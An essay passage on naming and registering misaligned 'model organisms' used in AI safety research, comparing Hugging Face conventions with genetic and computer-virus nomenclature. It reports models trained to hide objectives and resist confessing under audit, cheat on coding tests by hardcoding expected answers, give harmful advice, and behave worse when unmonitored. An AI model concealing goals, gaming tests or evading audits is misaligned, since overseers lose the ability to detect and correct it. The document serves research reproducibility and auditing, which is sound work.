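The number r is the adapter's rank. The adapter needs r(d + k) numbers for this matrix instead of dk. If the matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 numbers, while the full matrix has 25 million. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but researchers can merge the two and publish the result as a complete model.

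The last step is to measure the behaviour, usually by asking the specimen a fixed set of questions and having another AI model judge the answers.

### The emergent-misalignment models

Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, may also misbehave on unrelated subjects. The clearest early misaligned model with public weights was made from Qwen-Coder-32B, which has 32 billion weights. It was hard to study because it gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time.

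Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made cleaner misaligned models. They used GPT-4o to write three datasets of harmful answers to innocent questions, one each about medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, and each dataset made all nine misaligned. The best models were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time.

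A name for one of these models has to specify more than the dataset. When the team changed all the weights of Qwen-14B, up to 36% of its answers were misaligned after one pass through the data. Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10% with any dataset. The effect of the training depends on the base model, just as the effect of the diabetes mutation depends on the strain of mouse. With a single rank-1 adapter in one layer of Qwen-14B, 9.5% of answers were misaligned after training on the sports data, 16% on the medical data and 21.5% on the financial data.

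Even the dataset's name can be ambiguous. Turner and colleagues also wrote a harsher version of the medical data, with answers to the same questions. It might tell the user to eat a rusty nail, for example, when the usual version wrongly recommends iron supplements. "Bad medical advice" describes both versions, although the harsher one produced considerably more misalignment.

The percentages also depend on the test. Turner and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers, counting an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Several of the questions invite answers about money. The team notes that this test doesn't directly measure how widely the misbehaviour spreads beyond the training topic, though "emergent" refers to that spread.

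A commenter on the post thought the term "emergent misalignment" (EM) claimed too much, because bad medical advice is a fairly short step from other bad advice. The team replied that the disagreement was about definitions, and that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone murder her husband was a large step. If researchers later settle on a narrower definition, "EM" will remain in the names of models that no longer meet it, much as "diabetes" remained in the name of the leptin receptor gene.

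Other people have since trained models on the same kinds of data and named them in their own ways. According to its model card, traberph's *Qwen3-4B-EM-5K-R1* was made for a course at the University of Tübingen with the risky financial advice dataset. The name gives the base model and "EM" but not the dataset. 5K might mean 5,000 training examples, and R1 could mean a rank-1 adapter or a first run.

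The names of cds-jb's *em-bad_medical-narrow* and *em-bad_medical-broad* identify the training data but omit the base model, Qwen3-14B. Both models had the same training data and settings, except that the "narrow" one was also penalized for departing from the base model's answers to ordinary questions, which keeps its misalignment within medicine. A reader could easily assume that "narrow" and "broad" describe the training data, which was narrow for both.

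### One name for two auditing-game models

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, an exercise it called an auditing game. The objective concerned reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it exploited these biases while concealing that it did so.

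To give other researchers a version they could download, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They followed the same broad stages. They trained the model on documents about the biases, then to exploit them, and finally to resist questioning about them. But they changed several details, and the resulting model behaves differently:

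| | Anthropic's original | Llama replication |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One of Anthropic's own | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Documents about the biases | Each began with a tag | No tag |
| Training to exploit the biases | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Biases revealed when the model writes the user's next message | 1.2% of samples | Almost never |
| Biases revealed when the model completes a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Almost never |

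"The auditing game model organism" could refer to the model in either column. Suppose a researcher reads that text completion exposed the hidden objective, then tries it on the downloaded model and doesn't find the objective. The published result could look wrong only because the researcher tested a different model.

"The Llama replication" isn't specific enough either, because the team tested the model after each training stage. Automated questioning often got the model to reveal the biases before the final stage, but almost never did afterwards. Someone studying how models conceal their objectives therefore needs to know which checkpoint (the weights saved at one moment in training) a paper used.

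The names on Hugging Face only partly help. The auditing-agents account, which hosts training data from the replication, labels two of its datasets rm_sycophancy_sft and rm_sycophancy_dpo. "RM sycophancy" means pleasing the reward model, the objective that both specimens share. The account also has a model named llama-3.3-70b-sft-lora, a name that gives the base model, training method and file type, but no behaviour. It may be the comparison model that the team trained without DPO, which generalized less well, but the name would fit almost any Llama adapter.

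The write-up gives much of what the names omit, including the adapter rank (256), the learning rates and how the team built its training pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't hold a new auditing game, so users of the replication can't assume that human auditors would find it as easy or as hard to audit as the original.

### Seven models in one repository

A Hugging Face repository is a folder of files with its own address, and it can hold more than one model. Jiang and Roger (2026) put seven complete models and three adapters in a single repository, *success-axis-models*. They studied models that cheat on programming tasks by writing in the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. The "success axis" is a direction in the model's internal activity that they used to make cheating more or less common.

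The repository name "success-axis-models" gives the paper's subject but no base model, training method or behaviour. A citation of that name alone could refer to any of the seven models in the repository. Four of them cheat, two are "honest" models for comparison, and the last is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with only its number format changed.

The folder names are more useful. A reader can recognize the base model, the cheating and the merged adapter in qwen3-8b/success_cheater_hard_think_merged. "Hard" is less clear, because it could mean that the training problems were difficult. According to the card, Jiang and Roger trained the ordinary Qwen cheater on 851 pairs of answers and added 175 pairs based on the model's own cheating to make the hard version.

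Readers also need the model card to interpret the label "honest", which describes the purpose of the training better than its result. When a model was about to cheat, the hard Qwen cheater wrote in the expected answer 73% of the time, and the honest Qwen model still did so 43% of the time.

This card is unusually thorough. It gives the number of training pairs, the adapter settings, the teacher models that helped produce the data, and the names of the training scripts. It doesn't give random seeds or the exact versions of the base models. It refers readers to a separate repository for the full history, so the rest of the record would be lost if that repository disappeared.

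### How to read one long name

Szablewski's group publishes its models under the account model-organisms-for-real. One of them has the name olmo-2-0425-1b-narrow-dpo-military-hh-rlhf-clear-diff-v2. An outsider can decode about half of it:

| Part | Likely meaning | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| olmo-2 | A family of open models from the research institute Ai2 | Yes |
| 0425 | Released in April 2025 | Probably, by comparison with other OLMo names |
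| 1b | One billion weights | Yes |
| narrow | Trained mainly on examples of the chosen behaviour | Only by reading the paper and guessing |
| dpo | Direct preference optimization | Yes, with some background |
| military | The subject that sets off the behaviour | Partly, since "submarine" is missing |
| hh-rlhf | The public dataset from which the group adapted its examples | Yes, with some background |
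| clear-diff | Perhaps a clear difference between the two answers in each pair | No |
| v2 | The second version of the data, the training or the model | No |

Some hyphens in the name separate two parts and others belong inside one part, so software can't split the name reliably. Fly and yeast geneticists avoid this by giving each punctuation mark a fixed meaning. The "rlhf" is part of the dataset's name, but a newcomer might take it for the training method, because it normally stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

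"Olmo-2-0425-1b" doesn't fully identify the base model either. The card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists separate versions from successive stages of training, including one after DPO and a final "Instruct" version. Szablewski and colleagues started some specimens from the version before Ai2's DPO stage and others from the version after it, a distinction much like that between two substrains of mice. For their Gemma specimens, they put Google's gemma-3-1b-it through the OLMo preference training before adding the unusual behaviour, so the model they added it to was no longer quite Google's.

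The name also can't show how strong the behaviour is. The specimen in the paper that seems to match it most closely mentioned submarines in 74.9% of its answers to military questions. The OLMo model it came from already did so in 20.7%, so a single answer about submarines is poor evidence that someone has downloaded the right file.

These omissions matter because submarine models don't all give similar results. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 specimens using three behaviours, two base models and seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that specimens with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the behaviour with four techniques that examine a model's internal activity. Success varied widely with the training method, the base model and the source of the data.

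For example, the submarine models trained on adapted public data were easier to interpret than those trained on newly generated examples, so "hh-rlhf" is worth including in the name. The group made another 96 models by training a clean base model on answers from an existing specimen, or from a model instructed to behave like one. One technique identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on the models trained on specimens' answers, and in 41.1% of attempts on specimens made directly. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so a random seed is probably less important to record, though the group tested this with only one behaviour.

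A model's name and description can also conflict. Featherless is a company that runs published models for customers. Its page *gemma-3-1b-military-submarine-posthoc-fd-mixed* (2026) describes the model as a fine-tuned OLMo that tends to start its answers with particular letters, but the name indicates a Gemma model that talks about submarines. Somebody may have copied the description from another model, but a customer can't tell whether the name or the description is right without testing the model.

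### Collections of dozens or thousands

AuditBench has 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The team trained each behaviour into the models with either conversations or documents, then used one of two methods to train them not to confess it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 combinations. All 56 have the same fictitious identity, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", so a user can't tell which model they are talking to by asking its name.

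The auditing-agents account uses systematic names for models of this kind, such as qwen_32b_synth_docs_only_then_redteam_low_hardcode_test_cases. Each name gives the base model, the type of training data, the training against confession and the behaviour, in that order. The word "then" shows the order of the two training steps, much as worm geneticists list two mutations of one gene in the order they occurred. "Low" is harder to interpret, because the paper distinguishes the two methods of training against confession by name, not by level.

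The training steps belong in the name because they can affect how easily an auditor identifies a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model and guess its behaviour. With the most effective tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The same tool gave only modest gains on models trained on conversations. A paper that reports success with "the flattery model" therefore omits training details that could change the result. However, a name that ends in "hardcode_test_cases" reveals the behaviour to any auditor who sees it.

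Long names become less practical as collections grow. In *Spillover Model Organisms*, cds-jb published 2,783 adapters for Qwen3-14B, each trained on 48 invented documents to produce one narrow behaviour. They share one repository because Hugging Face limits users to 300 new repositories a day, so separate ones would have taken ten days. Each adapter has a short label, such as octopus_mammal for one that makes the model classify the octopus as a mammal. An index file lists each adapter's behaviour, its group and how far the behaviour spread to other topics.

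This resembles the worm system, in which a short name leads to a fuller record. It works well within the collection, but "octopus_mammal" means little without the repository's address. Some specimens have a copy at a second address. For example, the card for cds-jb's *Spillover model organism* describes bad_car_advice, which has a repository of its own. If the owner corrects only one copy, the same label will refer to two different models.

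Folder names can mislead when they make sense only within an experiment. The collection *sdf_can_detangle_em* includes a folder called BASELINE. A stranger would probably expect an untouched model, but the folder contains one trained on harmful financial advice. It is called a baseline because it skipped an earlier round of training on invented documents. The other models went through that round, and the researchers merged the resulting adapter into the base model before training the next one. Anyone who loads only the later adapter from one of these models onto the original base model will get a combination that the researchers didn't study.

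### What Hugging Face records

Every repository's address combines its owner's account name with a name the owner chooses. The account name partly serves as a laboratory code, because two owners can both use "cheater-v2" without a conflict. But accounts don't always correspond to laboratories. They can belong to a company, a project or one person with a nickname, and the mouse committee refuses to give codes to projects for this reason.

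Hugging Face also gives every saved change a commit hash, a long string of letters and digits calculated from the contents. The site shows the first seven characters. Like a mouse or worm identifier, the hash doesn't describe the model, but it identifies one saved state of the repository rather than the model itself. If the owner fixes a typo in the model card, the repository gets a new hash even though the model is the same.

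Hashes matter because owners can replace a model without changing its name. At one point the file list for auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* showed six commits, the latest being 19271f7. The weights were four days old, but the model card was about a month old. Two researchers who downloaded the model under that name a few weeks apart may therefore have tested different weights. Readers could check this if both researchers had reported the hash. But the sample code that Hugging Face displays usually includes only the repository's name, which loads the latest version.

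Another field records the base model, and the site uses this field to build a family tree. Jiang and Roger's repository is listed there among about 2,000 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. The repository's field omits gpt-oss-20b, the source of four of the seven models, so someone browsing the descendants of gpt-oss-20b would miss them. The field also can't record which stage of an unpublished, partly trained model an adapter needs.

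Software writes some model cards, possibly without anyone checking them. The card for michaelwaves' *hal9000-adapter* has the base model's name, "Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct", as its heading. Its sample code tries to load michaelwaves/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not the address where the card appears.

Owners can also request a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that publishers give to papers. The large language model BLOOM has one. A DOI is easier to cite than a hash, but it is optional, and a DOI for a repository with seven models doesn't identify which one a researcher used.

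Renaming a repository does little harm as long as the old address forwards to the new one. It is worse if the owner later puts another model at the old address, because old code will then load the wrong model without an error message. Deletion is easy to notice, but it can affect other people's work. An adapter contains only changes to a base model, so if the base model is deleted and nobody has kept a copy, every adapter made for it becomes useless.

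## What a naming scheme for misaligned AI models would need

Nobody appears to have published a scheme for naming or registering specimens. The closest proposal, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), is a code of practice under which safety researchers would treat trained models as community assets that others can cite. A fully compliant release has a version number, a stable identifier such as a DOI, a licence, and notes on the model's origin, required software and maintainer. Researchers who hold a model back for safety reasons can announce that it exists, explain those reasons, and release it later.

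Navaie's code doesn't cover how to form a name, which changes to a model make it a new one, or who settles conflicts. There may also be little demand for a naming scheme yet. Names matter most to people who test somebody else's model, and in a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim.

The scheme in the rest of this section is therefore only an illustration, based on the rules for naming genes, alleles and strains and on what researchers have learned about specimens. Nobody has proposed or adopted it.

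### Genetic units and their AI counterparts

| Genetics | AI models | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic background | Exact version of the base model | A company can withdraw a base model from everyone at once |
| Allele | Adapter | An adapter rarely fits a different base model |
| Strain that carries the allele | Merged checkpoint | Copies are exact, so they don't drift apart |
| Phenotype | Measured behaviour | A different prompt can change it immediately |
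| Gene | None | An adapter usually changes many parts of the model at once |

A mouse allele superscript such as tm1Unc needs a gene symbol in front of it, but an adapter has no single location that could take the gene's place. Worm allele names are a better pattern because they are unique without a gene symbol.

Adapters also can't move between base models the way alleles move between strains. Hummel's team bred one mutation into two strains of mice, so any difference between the mice had to come from the genetic background. An adapter's matrices must have the same dimensions as the base model's, so researchers who want the same behaviour in another model usually have to train it again. This produces a new set of weights, so if the two specimens behave differently, the cause could be the base model or the training run.

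Training steps can also blend together. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues froze the adapter that produced the behaviour, trained a second one to resist confessing, and added the two. In the notation used earlier, each altered matrix became

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Someone who has only the total change to a model can't work out its two parts, because many different pairs add up to the same total. The specimen's history is therefore lost unless somebody writes it down. By contrast, two mutations in one worm gene stay at separate places in the DNA, where a geneticist can read each of them.

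Because a model can be copied exactly, it doesn't drift as a mouse colony does, so its name needn't list the laboratories that have kept it. Laboratories also have a cheaper and more complete test of whether they have the same model than mouse geneticists have for mice. Two laboratories can confirm within minutes that their files are the same by comparing hashes, because changing a single weight gives a completely different hash.

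A hash can be too strict, because saving the same weights in another file format changes it. Matching hashes also don't guarantee the same behaviour, which depends on things outside the weights, such as the chat template (the fixed formatting that software puts around each message to mark who is speaking) and the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation).

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five specimens whose behaviour depends on the system prompt. One fails to warn users about obvious dangers only when the prompt indicates that nobody reviews its answers. The team tried ten ways of getting each specimen to reveal its behaviour, but the specimens did so no more often than control models without it. A researcher who accidentally swapped a specimen and its control might not discover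 the mistake by questioning them, but comparing their hashes would reveal it immediately.

Quantization changes a model's weights by rounding them to fewer digits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values a stored weight can take from 65,536 to 16, though each group of weights usually shares a scaling factor. The rounded model often behaves much like the original, but researchers need to check whether a particular misbehaviour has become stronger or weaker.

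Mouse strain names leave out diet and housing, which can also affect a phenotype, and papers report them separately. AI papers could treat the system prompt and chat template the same way. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues give each AuditBench model a system prompt with its fictitious identity during testing, so a user who omits the prompt isn't repeating their test.

### Identifiers and laboratory codes

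The case for a permanent identifier without meaning is strongest when the obvious alternative is to name a model after its behaviour. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B to find ones that clearly showed their intended behaviour, using preregistered criteria. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

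Seven models passed and six failed, including the ones trained for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia. The test was strict, and a model could fail because ordinary Qwen3-14B behaves in nearly the same way. But "the flattery model" is a poor name if another group can't clearly tell the model from ordinary Qwen3-14B by its flattery.

An arbitrary identifier avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep a lookup service running for as long as people read the papers. A check digit, like the one at the end of a book's ISBN, would catch most typing errors.

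A registered laboratory code with a local counter is easier to say and almost as free of meaning. It also works when a description can't distinguish the models. *MultiSTEVE-1s* is a collection of 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT, with more than 1,000 checkpoints. VPT is an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft, and it was found to kill villagers standing under leaves because it mistook them for tree trunks. The 140 versions share training settings and differ in the randomness of training, so any name based on the settings would fit all of them.

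It is less clear who should hold a code. The paper by Kane and colleagues lists six affiliations for its six authors, including a research training programme, two universities and two AI companies. A team like this may disperse when the paper is finished. The equivalent of a worm laboratory's head would be a senior researcher who expects to answer questions about the models years later.

The register should also refuse codes such as "sep" and "mar". Otherwise Excel would turn a laboratory's seventh specimen into 7 September.

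### The base model and the training method

A specimen's full name should include its base model for the same reason that a mouse's includes its genetic background. The model family isn't specific enough, but researchers often report little more. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 56,359 mentions of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only 14% of these mentions gave an exact version.

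The exact version of a base model can be a long commit hash, which would make the name unreadable, so the name could give the model's ordinary title and the record could give the hash. This works for models with public weights. If researchers train a specimen through a company's fine-tuning service, they may have no hash to report and no way to save the base model. Dong and colleagues found that about a third of the papers using closed models relied on at least one that the provider had since shut down. The record of such a specimen should state that outsiders can't preserve it.

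Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method matters too. Knowlton and Smith described two ways to record it, either in the name or in the database. The database seems clearly better for specimens, because researchers often combine several methods in one model.

Including the method in the name would also help auditors. For example, an auditor who saw "documents" in the name of an AuditBench model would know which tool was likely to work best. Authors would still need to describe the method in the paper for readers who don't look up the record.

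### Versions, synonyms and withdrawn names

As a basic rule for versions, a model could get a new name whenever its weights change and keep its existing name if only the model card changes.

Decimals like those used for mice would work poorly for retrained models. Calling a retrained version of specimen 7 "7.1" would show readers where it came from, but researchers can merge two specimens, and a decimal has room for only one parent. Two laboratories could also each make their own 7.1. In a blind test, an auditor who had worked out specimen 7's behaviour could reasonably guess from the name that 7.1 behaves the same way.

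A plain new number with a link to the parent avoids these problems, but readers have to look up the relationship. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* (2025) recommends such links for genomic data, each labeled with the type of relationship, so that a user can trace a processed file back to its biological source. For model specimens, the labels might be "trained further from", "merged from", "quantized from" and "replicates".

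Researchers will still use nicknames such as "the submarine model" in conversation, so each model's record needs to list them as synonyms. Someone has to collect these synonyms and disambiguate any that refer to several models, as gene databases do. Synonyms that describe a model's behaviour would also have to stay hidden during an audit.

If a laboratory has to withdraw a specimen because the files were wrong or the model turned out to be dangerous, nobody should reuse its name, and the record should remain, with the date and reason for the withdrawal. Deleting the record would leave readers of the original paper with no explanation, though a laboratory may not welcome a permanent record of its mistakes. For restricted models, Navaie proposes a public log that gives the type of material withheld, a date for reconsidering the decision, and the names of the people who made it.

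Failing another group's test is not a good reason to withdraw a model. Earlier papers used the six AuditBench models that didn't pass, so the scheme should keep their records and add the new result.

Reserving names privately matters less for AI models than for mouse genes, because nobody else can take a laboratory's next number if the laboratory has its own code. The laboratory may still want a private record before publication so that its paper can include a working identifier. The public list would then be incomplete, as it is for mouse genes. At conferences with anonymous review, the model would need a temporary name until the reviewers had finished, because the laboratory code would reveal who wrote the paper.

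### Names that don't give the answer away

Geneticists want names to be informative, but an informative name can ruin an audit. FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, has published a dataset called hidden-goal-model-organism-deception-dataset-nemotron3-super-v1. If a specimen had a similar name, an auditor would learn from it that the specimen was deceptive and had a hidden goal before asking any questions. An AI auditor could find the name in a folder path or settings file even if nobody meant to show it.

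Mistakes of this kind are hard to recover from with human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that people who have learned the answer can't take part in the same auditing game again. AI agents can start afresh, but only if they don't already know the possible answers.

AuditBench shows how much an AI investigator could gain from knowing the list of possible behaviours. The investigator ends each audit with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Because there are only 14 behaviours, an investigator that had memorized the list could name ten at random, without examining the model, and succeed 71% of the time (10/14). The actual investigator succeeded in 58% of its attempts with the best tool. The list is now public, so AI models trained on recent text may have seen it.

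Numbers can also reveal a model's behaviour. AuditBench has four Llama models for each behaviour. If a laboratory numbered them in order of behaviour, an auditor who worked out the behaviour of model 21 could guess that of model 22. The laboratory should assign the numbers in random order and include harmless control models in the same series.

Even a meaningless name doesn't keep an audit blind once the model's record is public, because the auditors can look it up. The organizers could therefore give each model a temporary alias and keep the key secret until the audit ends, much as drug trials label bottles with codes. Auditors who have the weights could still calculate the hash and search the register for it, so the organizers would then have to block access to the register or use models whose records are unpublished.

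The laboratory may also want to prove that it didn't change the answer afterwards. Before the audit, it can describe the behaviour in a file and publish the file's hash. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise an auditor could hash likely descriptions until one matched.

### Naming four models

Suppose the team that made the Llama replication of Anthropic's auditing game model had registered the code "shr", and the final checkpoint was the team's seventh specimen. The checkpoint's full name would be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct(shr7). A paper could give the full name once and then use "shr7", just as worm researchers write e1506.

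| Model | Full name | What readers learn from the name | What they have to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released specimen | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct(shr7) | The base model, who made the specimen and which one it is | Its behaviour, training and exact base version |
| A version the same team trained further | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct(shr12) | The base model and maker are the same, but the weights differ | That it came from shr7, and what the team changed |
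| A four-bit copy of the released specimen | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct(shr7-q4) | It is shr7 with rounded weights | The rounding method, and whether anyone has tested the behaviour again |
| Another laboratory's replication | Qwen3-14B(kob3) | The maker, base model and weights are all different | That the laboratory meant to reproduce shr7 |

The checkpoints from the two earlier training stages could be named shr5 and shr6, so readers would know which one a paper had tested.

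The record for shr7 would include the remaining details, for example that Sheshadri and colleagues kept five of the biases out of the second stage's training data to test whether the model would exploit biases it hadn't practised. Retraining shr7 on all the biases would spoil that test, so the retrained model would need a different name even if it behaved like the original in ordinary conversation.

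The suffix "-q4" is only a reminder, like the worm suffix "ts". Two programs can round the same weights differently, so each published copy would have its own hash in the record. If someone trained the rounded copy further, the result would get a new number.

Suppose a reader can't reproduce a published result about shr7. If the reader used shr7-q4, the obvious next step is to try the unrounded weights. If the reader used shr12, the first step is to find out what the extra training did. A failure with kob3 is harder to interpret, because both its base model and its training run differ from those of shr7. A laboratory could help separate the two effects by training several specimens from each base model and comparing the variation within each group with the difference between the groups.

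None of the four names reveals the behaviour. This is useful in an audit but inconvenient in a talk, where most people would rather hear "the reward model specimen" than "shr7". A speaker can give the full name once and then use the nickname, as with "5xFAD" mice.

### Three positions

Researchers could cite a repository address and a file hash instead of adopting a new naming scheme. Both are free, and anyone with the file can check the hash without trusting a curator. Most people who use specimens write code and load models by address anyway, so they would only have to cite the exact file and hash instead of the repository's name. But hashes don't show how models are related. The hashes of shr7 and shr7-q4 look as unrelated as those of any two files. And if the owner deletes the repository, readers can't use the hash to recover the file.

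A second position is that good structured records make a naming scheme unnecessary. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) argues that many trained models can't be reused because their documentation is poor and lacks a common standard. It compares model cards on Hugging Face with templates from a draft standard. With structured records, software could find every specimen trained on documents from a given base model. Recording a new training method would require only a new entry in a field, which would avoid disputes over names.

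The difficulty is getting people to fill in the fields. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* reports that genomics researchers often describe this as a major burden, partly because they have to retype information. AI researchers could avoid much of this work because the training script already contains the base model, the data files and the settings, so it could write most of the record. People would still need a short name for the model.

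The third position is that the field needs a registry with a small committee, because no single laboratory can make sure that two groups don't get the same code, keep a record after its owner loses interest, and decide what to do when one label refers to two models. The staff can be very small, since one person at a time has handled most naming decisions in the worm system. The objection is that a committee can become a bottleneck, or that researchers may ignore it.

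### What happened to computer virus names

Anti-virus researchers have tried a naming committee, a central register and structured records. In 1991 the informal Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) agreed on a naming convention. CARO sorted viruses into families by the similarity of their code. Bitdefender gives the example Stoned.Michelangelo.A, in which Stoned is the family, Michelangelo the group and A the variant.

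Vesselin Bontchev, one of the convention's three designers, explains why names based on behaviour had failed. Many viruses did nothing noticeable except copy themselves, and unrelated viruses could play the same tune. Researchers also described the same effect in different words, such as "Bouncing Ball" and "Ping Pong". Numeric names also caused problems, because people misremembered them and closely related viruses could get very different numbers.

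The three designers also chose official names for individual viruses. Skulason (1994) wrote in *CARO* that the group encouraged anti-virus companies to use these names but could not make them. The committee kept up while there were fewer than about 10,000 known malicious programs. By the time Bontchev documented the scheme, there were nearly 250,000, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. The convention was still the most widely used, but no product followed it completely.

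The convention also gave no way to tell which name belonged to which virus. One company could call a virus MyDoom.BQ while another called it MyDoom.ED, and both names would be valid. Bontchev describes a user whose scanners reported five viruses: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. When she removed one, the others disappeared too, because all five names referred to the same virus.

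In 2005 the US government's computer emergency team launched Common Malware Enumeration (CME), a central register run by the nonprofit MITRE. *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (Kuo and Beck, 2005) presented it as a remedy for the confusion over malware names. According to MITRE's *About CME*, the register was meant to provide a neutral shared index, not to replace the names that companies used. For example, CME-681 was the worm that F-Secure called Sober.Y and Trend Micro called WORM_SOBER.AG (MITRE, 2005).

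In November 2006 MITRE expected companies to submit only a handful of threats to the register, and it began assigning numbers to the most common ones. eWeek reports that the register ended with 39 entries, the last from January 2007. It may have closed because people most needed a common name in the first hours of an outbreak, but MITRE waited until it could judge how serious the outbreak was. MITRE's *News & Events* gives another plausible reason, that attackers had moved from worldwide outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public had less need for common names. According to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)*, the work then moved to a project that describes malware by its attributes.

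Much of this trouble arose because strangers write viruses, disguise them and release them without warning, and several companies then discover the same one independently. A specimen's makers know what they have made and can name it before anyone else sees it. In this respect specimens are more like software vulnerabilities, which, as eWeek notes, people often disclose with a description and a fix. Hashes should also work better for specimens than for viruses, because a specimen's makers have no reason to disguise the files.

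The history is a stronger argument against a committee that approves every name. The Hugging Face collection alone has 2,783 adapters, more than a quarter of the number of viruses at which CARO's committee fell behind. With registered codes and local counters, the committee would handle only new codes and disputes. Each record could hold the hash and the training details, so the first two positions are better seen as parts of a workable registry than as alternatives to it.

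Bontchev notes that a complete reference collection of viruses would have helped to settle names, but nobody could decide who should have access. Giving it only to trusted members would have put newcomers at a disadvantage. For one class of viruses, researchers partly solved this by circulating data that identified each virus without including the virus. A registry of dangerous AI models could likewise publish each model's record and hash while the laboratory keeps the weights.

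It would still have no way to make researchers use the names. Some of CARO's members couldn't even persuade their own employers to use the official ones. Conferences and Hugging Face would have more influence, since they could ask for a registered name when someone submits a paper or uploads a specimen, though experience with RRIDs suggests they would have to ask each author directly.
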